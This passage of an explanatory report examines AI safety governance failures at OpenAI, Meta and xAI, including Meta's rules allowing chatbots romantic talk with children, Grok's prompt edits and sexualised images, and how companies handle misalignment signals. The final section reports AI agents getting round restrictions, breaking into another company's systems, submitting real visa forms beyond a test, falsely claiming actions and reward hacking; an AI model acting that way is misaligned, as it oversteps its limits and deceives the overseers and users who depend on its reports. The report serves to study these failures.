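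| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13 | The system uses several signals and can take two weeks; users get some extra protection in the meantime |

OpenAI's reply about parental alerts is plausible. The institute received alerts only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and it suspects that the system sends them only after such a history has built up. But those accounts would also have had time to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation equally well. Testing accounts that had been linked for several days but had no sensitive history would help settle this.

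The reply about crisis referrals is much weaker, because a count of hotline messages doesn't show how often ChatGPT failed to give one when it was needed. Suppose that 1,000 teenage conversations needed a referral in one month and ChatGPT gave 600. If 2,000 needed one the next month and it gave 1,400, referrals would more than double, but ChatGPT would still miss 30% of the conversations that needed one. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would have to publish the share ChatGPT misses. Other research is consistent with the finding. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published two days after the institute's verdict, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to direct users to help.

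The two sides mostly agree on the facts about age but disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI has a reason not to believe everyone who claims to be 13, since adults may say this as a joke or to test the system. But a two-week wait is long for a teenager in crisis, and the protections during it are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens.

The institute also found that some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The rating is severe partly because the institute required a score of at least 95% on each of five serious harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. That threshold may be too strict, and the institute gets some of its funding from the industry it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control. But it set a pass mark and then applied it, whereas OpenAI announced none when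 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

The institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version, but had no power to make the company comply. A week after the verdict, the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI in a coordinated action. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Unlike the institute or a worried employee at OpenAI, the states can ask a court to order changes.

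## How did Meta come to approve chatbot rules that allowed romantic talk with children?

In early 2025, it was not obvious who at OpenAI was responsible for helping users in distress. Meta, by contrast, had written rules on how its chatbots should treat children, and several departments had approved them. Those rules allowed romantic conversations with children until a news agency asked about them in August 2025. Meta's safety framework could not have caught the problem, but the departments that approved the rules could have. Internal messages suggest that Meta's leaders had also resisted some of the limits that safety staff wanted.

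### The content standards

The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta noted in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Reuters reviewed a copy, and Global News published the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

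| Subject | What chatbots could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child; praise a child's attractiveness | Describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | Write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Use hate speech in other cases |
| False information | Write that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if they added that this was untrue | Make such a claim without the disclaimer |
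| Advice | Discuss law, health and money in general terms | Give definitive advice, or encourage users to break the law |
| Violent images | Show adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked | Show death or gore |

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, the company removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which banned sexualised content about children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company had not revised other passages that Reuters pointed out, and it declined to comment on the examples about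 race and the royal family or to share the updated document.

If Stone is right about the other policies, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules and the approvers missed the conflict. Reuters found several related passages on children, with sample sentences and a stricter limit for those under 13, so someone had evidently thought about where to draw the line. The approvers could more easily have missed a single bad example in a document of that length.

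Meta's long experience of moderating social media may help explain why it approved the rules. A platform that hosts billions of posts has to decide which offensive material to tolerate, and the chatbot standards read like rules for making that decision. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company allowing a user to post troubling material is different from a company producing the material itself. She was puzzled that Meta had accepted the passage on race.

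### Working back from catastrophe

Meta had published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, six months before the Reuters report. The framework's method, which Meta (2025) calls "outcomes-led", starts with a list of catastrophes the company must try to prevent. For each one, staff write threat scenarios describing how someone could use a model to cause it. They then identify the skills the model would need.

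One of the outcomes is a fully automated break-in to a large company's well-protected network. In the matching scenario, a model carries out the whole attack, from entering the network to stealing the company's most valuable secrets, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge. The model would need to solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. Meta tests for that skill first and, if the model has it, investigates whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack.

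The result determines what Meta does with the model. Under the 2025 version, Meta could release a model that gave an attacker no significant help. It would hold back one that gave significant help until safeguards had reduced the risk. If a model uniquely enabled a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop developing it.

The framework covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta acknowledged that it assessed other risks elsewhere.

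A rule about conversations with children would not have triggered this process, because the framework applied to new models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and changing the content standards does not make a model more capable. Even if staff had proposed harm to children as a new outcome, it would have had to meet four criteria, which OpenAI later adapted for its own framework.

The harm might have met some of Meta's criteria. A manipulative chatbot could plausibly lead to serious injury, and Meta set no minimum number of victims. Nearly a billion people were using its assistant each month by May 2025, according to a letter on Meta's chatbots from the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), so even a rare harm could have affected many children. But a catastrophe also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta could reduce this harm by changing the rule, as it did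 in August. The test for unique enablement would have been another obstacle, because other companies' chatbots could flirt too.

### The 2026 version

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is still the latest. It adds a third area, loss of control, which covers models that evade testing or monitoring. Meta also plans to study nuclear and radiological threats and AI systems that operate machinery, but it hasn't included them yet because it considers its methods for testing them too immature.

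Some of the wording is stricter and some is looser. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario to count as high-risk, which would remove one of the obstacles to covering chatbots' treatment of children. But Meta has changed the label of its top level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

Meta has kept the criterion about timing and now explicitly leaves catastrophic harms that "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" to "other safety and integrity processes". The framework therefore still does not cover romantic conversations with children.

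The framework does cover one kind of false intimacy. Its cybersecurity outcomes include mass fraud, for example through scams in which an AI persona grooms victims over a long period. A model that could pretend to love thousands of people to steal their savings might therefore be too dangerous to release without safeguards, but the framework has no equivalent test for a model that tells a child it loves them.

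The 2026 version also uses tests of how a model tends to behave. Once a model is capable enough to raise concerns about loss of control, Meta expects it to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. So Meta can set a pass mark for behaviour, and could in principle set one for how its chatbots talk to minors.

Meta does test for child safety in other ways. Before releasing its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it checked the model against what Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "long-standing safety policies", which cover child safety and violence. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes the results in a part on matters outside the framework. Meta also requires a risk review before any launch, so a bad result could still delay a product, though the framework doesn't require it.

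Meta says it now trains its models on the reasons behind its safety rules as well as the rules. This may help a model handle situations nobody anticipated. But this training would not have corrected the 2025 standards, because a model that understood them perfectly would still have learned that romantic talk with a child was acceptable.

### What safety staff advised

The best evidence about Meta's internal debate comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. A January 2026 filing in the case made public some employees' emails and messages about AI companions, which Meta had launched in early 2024. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of these emails and messages.

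In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions with the persona of someone under 18. He did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because it sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

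New Mexico alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the safety staff's recommendations. The messages only partly support this. According to one from February 2024, he wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, as Sinha and Davis were asking. He also wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers.

But a summary of a meeting that month says Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". A ban on explicit conversations would also have left room for milder romantic ones. The content standards drew a similar line for children, but the messages do not show that his views shaped the standards.

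Parental controls are the clearest example of leaders overruling staff. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI team's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". In the same exchange, employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that people under 18 would be allowed to use.

This evidence is second-hand, since the documents cited in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote, and a manager who wants to end an argument may overstate the chief executive's view. Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. The messages are still good evidence that senior safety staff raised the problem early and that people above them decided how much of their advice to accept.

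Meta also struggled to enforce the limits it did set. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Although that figure is the worst result, not an average, it suggests that a better rule would not have been enough without better enforcement.

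### Ownership and the power to decide

Meta's failure was mainly in what it decided to allow. It had a document that covered the subject, departments that approved the document, and senior staff whose job was child safety. The case is therefore poor evidence that narrow frameworks leave harms with nobody responsible for them.

The lawyers and engineers who approved the document may not have read every example in its more than 200 pages, so their approval may not mean they agreed with all of it. Reuters does not list a child safety team among the approvers, though some of its members may have belonged to the public policy department, which is listed. If the child safety specialists never saw the passages, the process had a formal owner but left out the people most likely to object. Reuters does not report when Meta approved the passages, so it is unclear whether the approvers knew about the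 objections from early 2024.

Adding child safety to the framework might have forced Meta to test for it, but would not have given Sinha or Davis a veto. A "leadership team" approved releases under the 2025 version, and the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk makes that decision under the current one.

Meta is also developing a confidential way for staff to report breaches of the framework and serious dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. An employee with Sinha's objection would still have to rely on the company's general complaints policy.

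Publishing the rules might have helped more. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and the South Carolina letter cited that story the following month. The passages on children were still in the standards in August, and Meta removed them only when Reuters asked about the text itself. The text was much harder to defend than a chatbot's mistakes. Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the standards confidential but found it frustrating because such documents are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave.

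In the 2026 framework, Meta promises to publish a "model spec" setting out how it wants its models to behave, and to report how well they follow it. The spec is meant to cover, among other things, honesty and when a model should refuse a request. Meta does not specifically promise to include its rules on romance or minors, which outsiders would most need to see.

### Inquiries and the New Mexico judgment

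Politicians reacted quickly to the Reuters report. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September 2025, and said he intended to find out who had approved the standards and how long they had been in effect. The drafts could show whether the passages on children were added late by mistake or had survived several rounds of review. Senator Ed Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and young people in 2023, again urged the company to keep minors off them.

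By November 2025 some senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. California had already passed a law that requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

The New Mexico case went to trial in February 2026. A jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance by harming children's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to pay another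 $567 million, mostly for treatment.

The case was mainly about social media features such as recommendations and notifications, so these sums do not measure the harm done by chatbots. The judge's section on chatbots is only three paragraphs long. In it, the judge does not discuss the staff emails or decide whether Zuckerberg overruled anyone.

However, the judge was unimpressed by Meta's defence on chatbots and thought the company should have expected teenagers to misuse them. Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use chatbots as instructed, even though it had argued at length that they constantly find ways round its safety tools.

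For five years, Meta must prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis recommended in January 2024. A court can therefore make safety staff's advice binding, but this court did so more than two and a half years after they gave it, and only for one state.

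It is also unclear whether the order's ban covers WhatsApp, where Meta also offers chatbots. The judge wrote that the measures apply to Facebook and Instagram and not to WhatsApp, but the paragraph on chatbots makes no such exception. Meta must file public progress reports at the end of each June and December, which should help show how it interprets the ban. The five-year period pauses during any appeal if Meta pays a bond.

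Later in August, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general from US states and territories. The main terms in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) are daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, blocks on using its apps at night, and muted notifications during school hours. These terms could reduce how long a teenager spends with a chatbot inside those apps, but they do not restrict the content of its replies.

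### Teenagers' access in 2026

Meta made its biggest change in January 2026, before the trial, when it removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it could build a new version. This went further than the parental controls that staff had requested in 2024, because it did not require parents to do anything.

Teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant. In October 2026 Meta brought parental supervision tools to the assistant's app worldwide (MediaPost, *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026). Parents can restrict their children's use and see which topics their children have raised, but they can't read the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). This gives teenagers some privacy, which matters if they are asking about something they can't discuss at home. But a parent might see that a child had asked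 about relationships without learning that the chatbot had answered as a romantic partner.

Meta has been more cautious with Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "built for everyone", but it is only for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

All of these protections depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. The New Mexico judge called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that federal privacy law limited what a court could order. The judge instead adopted measures Meta had proposed, while calling them "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta believes a user in New Mexico is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise. The New Mexico Department of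 Justice now wants the state legislature to require age verification.

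## What did Grok's failures show about xAI's safety process?

Several departments at Meta approved the rules that let its chatbots flirt with children. Faulty changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, reached the public with much less review. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI's safety framework was only a draft at the time, but the finished version would probably not have stopped either failure. Around the turn of 2026 Grok produced millions of sexualised images, many edited from photographs of real people. By then xAI had a framework in force, and safety staff had repeatedly warned about such images.

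### How an edited prompt changes a product

A chatbot's answer depends on its model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and on the text the model reads before it replies. The user writes some of that text. The company writes the rest, the system prompt, which tells the model how to behave. If W stands for the weights, s for the system prompt and u for the user's message, then

answer = f(W, s, u)

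A company that tests a model before release learns how the model behaves with one particular system prompt. If an engineer later replaces that prompt, the weights stay the same, but the old test results may no longer describe the product.

An engineer can edit a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer. This makes prompts useful for quick repairs, and OpenAI edited ChatGPT's on the night it began withdrawing its sycophantic update. But a company that runs safety tests only on new models will not test an edit like this.

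### The South Africa replies of May 2025

xAI had an early warning in February 2025, when users noticed that Grok was ignoring sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company reversed the prompt edit responsible, and its chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports.

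At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began answering harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. xAI said the edit instructed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which broke company policy. It did not name the person or disclose the wording. Grok claimed that its prompt had instructed it to accept the genocide story as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that chatbots often make things up about themselves.

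xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that someone had circumvented it (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). The company evidently had a rule without a reliable way to enforce it. It promised more checks on employees' edits and constant monitoring of Grok's replies, and it began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

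Testing the new prompt with a few dozen everyday questions would probably have exposed this fault, because Grok raised the subject in reply to harmless questions.

### The Hitler posts of July 2025

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI changed code that helped determine what Grok read before replying on X. The company later said this had accidentally brought back old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

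xAI had promised constant monitoring in May, so 16 hours is a long time. Publishing the prompts did not prevent the failure either. If the old instructions entered through other code, as xAI said, someone who checked only the published prompt might not have seen them. xAI removed the code, and it also reversed changes to the prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported.

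Musk explained the failure differently. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix its politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. These explanations can be compatible, since bad instructions could bring out something the model had learned from its training data. Deleting the instructions would then leave what it had learned in place.

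Grok 4, which xAI launched that same week, also had problems. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the earlier posts and called itself "MechaHitler" again. It also sometimes looked up what Musk thought when asked for its own opinion. xAI edited the prompt again and published the change, so Willison (2025) could identify the sentence instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis. Publishing the change made the repair easier for outsiders to check, but they could do so only after something had gone wrong.

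### Four versions of a framework

xAI (2025) released the first draft of its *Risk Management Framework* on 10 February 2025 and promised an update within three months. It published the finished version on 20 August, more than three months late and six weeks after the Hitler posts.

The draft would not have applied to Grok in any case. xAI (2025) limited it to future models "not currently in development", and the company later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024.

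| Version | Risks covered | Numerical criteria for release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use; loss of control | Placeholders such as "X%", with examples |
| August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; is dishonest less than half the time on MASK |
| December 2025 | The same, including catastrophic risk as California defines it | The same |
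| June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None stated |

In the final August version, xAI (2025) replaced the placeholders with two real criteria but weakened other commitments. The draft had counted safeguards as adequate only if a model met the stated thresholds, but the final version makes test results one of "various factors" in a release decision. xAI also changed "would" to "may" in its commitment to hold a post-mortem after a significantly harmful event.

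MASK, the honesty test, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would meet xAI's criterion. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and complains that xAI did not say whether it had met its biology and chemistry threshold.

xAI (2025) revised the policy on 30 December to comply with California's new law. The latest version took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) adopts the four risks in the EU's code of practice and promises to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It mentions "risk tiers" but does not describe them, so outsiders have less to check than they had under the two weak criteria.

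### Would the framework have caught either episode?

If the August 2025 version had been in force from the start of that year, its main clauses would have applied to the two episodes roughly as follows.

| Clause | South Africa replies | Hitler posts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on restricted biology and chemistry answers | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Limit on dishonesty in MASK | Might register the false claims, but only if xAI reran the test with the new prompt | Unlikely to register praise for Hitler |
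| Extra safeguards for requests that risk mass violence or weapons of mass destruction | No, because the questions were innocuous | Probably not, unless a user asked for help with violence |
| Monitoring on X for untruthfulness and sycophancy | Yes, after the replies appeared | Arguably, if Grok was too compliant |
| Shutdown when a system makes a catastrophe more likely | No | No |
| Anonymous reports that xAI is not following the framework | Only if the edit broke the framework | Only if the update broke the framework |

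Even the entry for MASK may be too favorable. If a model's prompt told it to believe a falsehood, the model could give the same false answer with and without pressure, and the test would count it as honest.

The monitoring clause is the only one that clearly fits these failures, and it works after the public has seen the result. xAI presented Grok's exposure on X as an advantage because the company could watch for problems and respond rapidly. Six weeks after the Hitler posts, it also wrote that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. The propensities it measured were deception and sycophancy, which do not cover hatred of a particular group.

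The framework also lists the system prompt as one of its safeguards, because xAI uses it to tell Grok to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive people. An employee who can change the prompt without review could therefore weaken a protection against weapons as easily as one against racism, yet the August text does not require new tests after an edit. The 2026 version comes closer, since xAI may run further tests after a serious incident or when it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a risk have materially changed. This could cover a major prompt edit, but only if someone recognised the edit as major beforehand.

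### The sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph by asking. From late December, users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

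The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. Both could be true, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

By 9 January xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers. Victims and lawmakers called this insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers (ForkLog, *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*). The separate Grok app still made such images for users in the United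 States.

The restrictions did not end the problem. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that Grok was still hosting such images in June. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

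xAI dated its third framework 30 December, one day into the period that the campaign group measured. Nothing in its two numerical criteria concerned images, and California's definition of catastrophic risk did not cover them either. The 2026 version might cover a similar launch. Its reasons for retesting a model include a new integration that materially increases risk, and it recognises harm to "fundamental rights". But xAI would first have to decide that sexualised images were a systemic risk, since they don't fit any of its four named domains.

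### The safety team and its warnings

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two people interviewed for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the staff shortage also affected the risks covered by xAI's framework.

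The social network's own safety teams repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Their filters mostly caught child abuse material by comparing it with known illegal images, a method that misses images Grok has just created.

Signs of the problem also appeared long before December. From the spring of 2025, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by summer it had dropped that protocol.

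Shortly before the scandal, Musk told staff at a meeting that he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Around the same time, three safety staff, including the head of product safety, announced they were leaving. Another source told CNN that employees at X had consistently raised concerns about Grok's content, including with Musk. After further departures in early 2026, a former employee said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company" (quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*).

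A lawsuit gives a somewhat different picture of Musk. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety findings to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left. His complaint claims that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to obey the law and set up safety processes, and tried to avoid safety testing required by the EU (eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*). These are one side's allegations, but they are a reason not to attribute every decision at xAI to Musk.

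xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal, including people to work on abuse and child safety. It still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), falling from fourth place to seventh.

### The regulators

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is investigating X as the platform where the images spread. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of the Online Safety Act in covering chatbots themselves.

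Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in mid-October, with no findings against the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It expected to give another update before the end of the year.

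The European Commission opened its own investigation in January, under the EU's Digital Services Act, and had not reached a decision by early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had produced three such reports and none of them assessed Grok. One report called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of the platform or closely connected to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave chatbots out of their assessments. California's attorney general has also investigated, and the EU has since banned AI tools for undressing people in pictures.

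### Which explanation fits?

xAI's delay in finishing its safety framework does not explain Grok's failures. The company missed its own deadline and had no framework in force during either 2025 episode, but the finished version would not have required a test that would have caught either one. When the image tools later reached X, a finished framework was in force.

xAI's framework was too narrow for any clause to apply, but it is harder to show that a wider one would have changed the outcome. The framework was already broader than OpenAI's in one respect, since it measured sycophancy and set a pass mark for honesty. A category for sexualised images would have given the safety staff a rule to cite, but they would still have needed people to run the tests and leaders willing to act on the results.

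Poor control over changes to Grok best explains its 2025 failures. In February and May, employees made edits that xAI disowned, and in July a routine update had an effect that xAI says it did not intend. Software that required a second person to approve each edit could have stopped the one in May. Preventing the July failure would have required testing the whole system with provocative posts as well as polite questions, and trying the update on a small share of users first.

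But better control of edits would not have stopped the images. xAI chose to put the editing tools on X, and its leaders had heard the objections. Musk's preferences and the company's wish to grow better explain that choice. Musk had been pressing to make Grok more popular and had promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with December. The evidence doesn't show whether Musk's dislike of restrictions or his interest in growth mattered more, since both favoured the same decision.

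Musk's influence on the 2025 episodes is less clear. The February edit protected him from criticism, and the May edit concerned South Africa, where he was born. An employee might make such changes to please him without being asked. xAI has never published evidence showing who wrote the May instruction or why.

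## Who deals with a deployed model that misbehaves short of catastrophe?

Grok's worst posts appeared on a public social network, where xAI could easily see them. Other faults first show up in a support ticket or a security alert, and someone has to recognise the problem and tell a person who can act on it. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed AI agents getting round their restrictions. In July, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had a safety framework and an incident-response plan, but no clear rule about which misbehaviour was serious enough to stop a test.

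### Misalignment signals

A misalignment signal is an observed case of a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions, short of catastrophe. Sometimes the model falsely reports what it has done, as when ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI staff. A coding agent that claimed to have run tests it had skipped would be another example. A related behavior is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted.

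Other signals are unauthorised actions by agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy would not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them.

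A third kind is a harmful disposition toward users, such as the sycophancy of the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

Signals matter partly because of the harm they do now, which may be slight, as with the visa forms. They also give evidence about stronger models. Suppose that a company runs an agent n times, that it attempts something forbidden in a share p of those runs, and that a share s of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is

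n × p × s

A model that attempts something harmful in 0.1% of its runs will make about 100 attempts in 100,000 runs. If only 1% of them succeed, the company sees one incident and may dismiss it as a fluke. If the next model makes attempts at the same rate but succeeds half the time, there will be about 50 incidents. The company would have had much more warning if it had counted all the earlier attempts, not just the one that did damage.

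On 8 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI could not open some documents it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried and failed to break through to the internet. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded.

Test results may still exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI attributes the July break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is more reassuring for ChatGPT's customers than for outsiders, because companies have to test models without the usual protections, and the July tests harmed a real company.

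### Following a complaint through the company

Suppose a customer complains that ChatGPT said it had cancelled an insurance policy when it hadn't. A support ticket like this can start an assessment under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to OpenAI, staff first decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, then how severe it is and which teams to tell. A response team looks for the root cause, and the company may hold a retrospective "if needed".

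The cause largely determines who deals with the problem next. If the software connecting ChatGPT to the insurer failed, product engineers can repair it. If the model tends to claim success whatever happens, the staff responsible for its behaviour can change its instructions, but alignment researchers may have to change its training. The researchers are also best equipped to find out how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour.

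Security staff would probably get involved only if the agent had entered a system it should not have. OpenAI has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, so an agent's misbehaviour may come under either plan or both. A support worker could also treat a false claim about an insurance policy as an ordinary mistake and not escalate it.

Misbehavior by a deployed model is even further from the Safety Advisory Group's remit. The Preparedness Framework's research categories include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which are the closest matches for most signals. But OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment only if the model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category such as cybersecurity. OpenAI must also show that its safeguards would withstand a model that tends to undermine them, but again only if the model is High or Critical.

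This condition makes sense for preventing severe harm from the model in question, since a weak model that lies can do only limited damage, but it makes less sense if the lie is evidence about the model's successors. The advisory group might eventually see a pattern in its periodic reviews, but no one is required to tell the group about a single signal from a weaker model.

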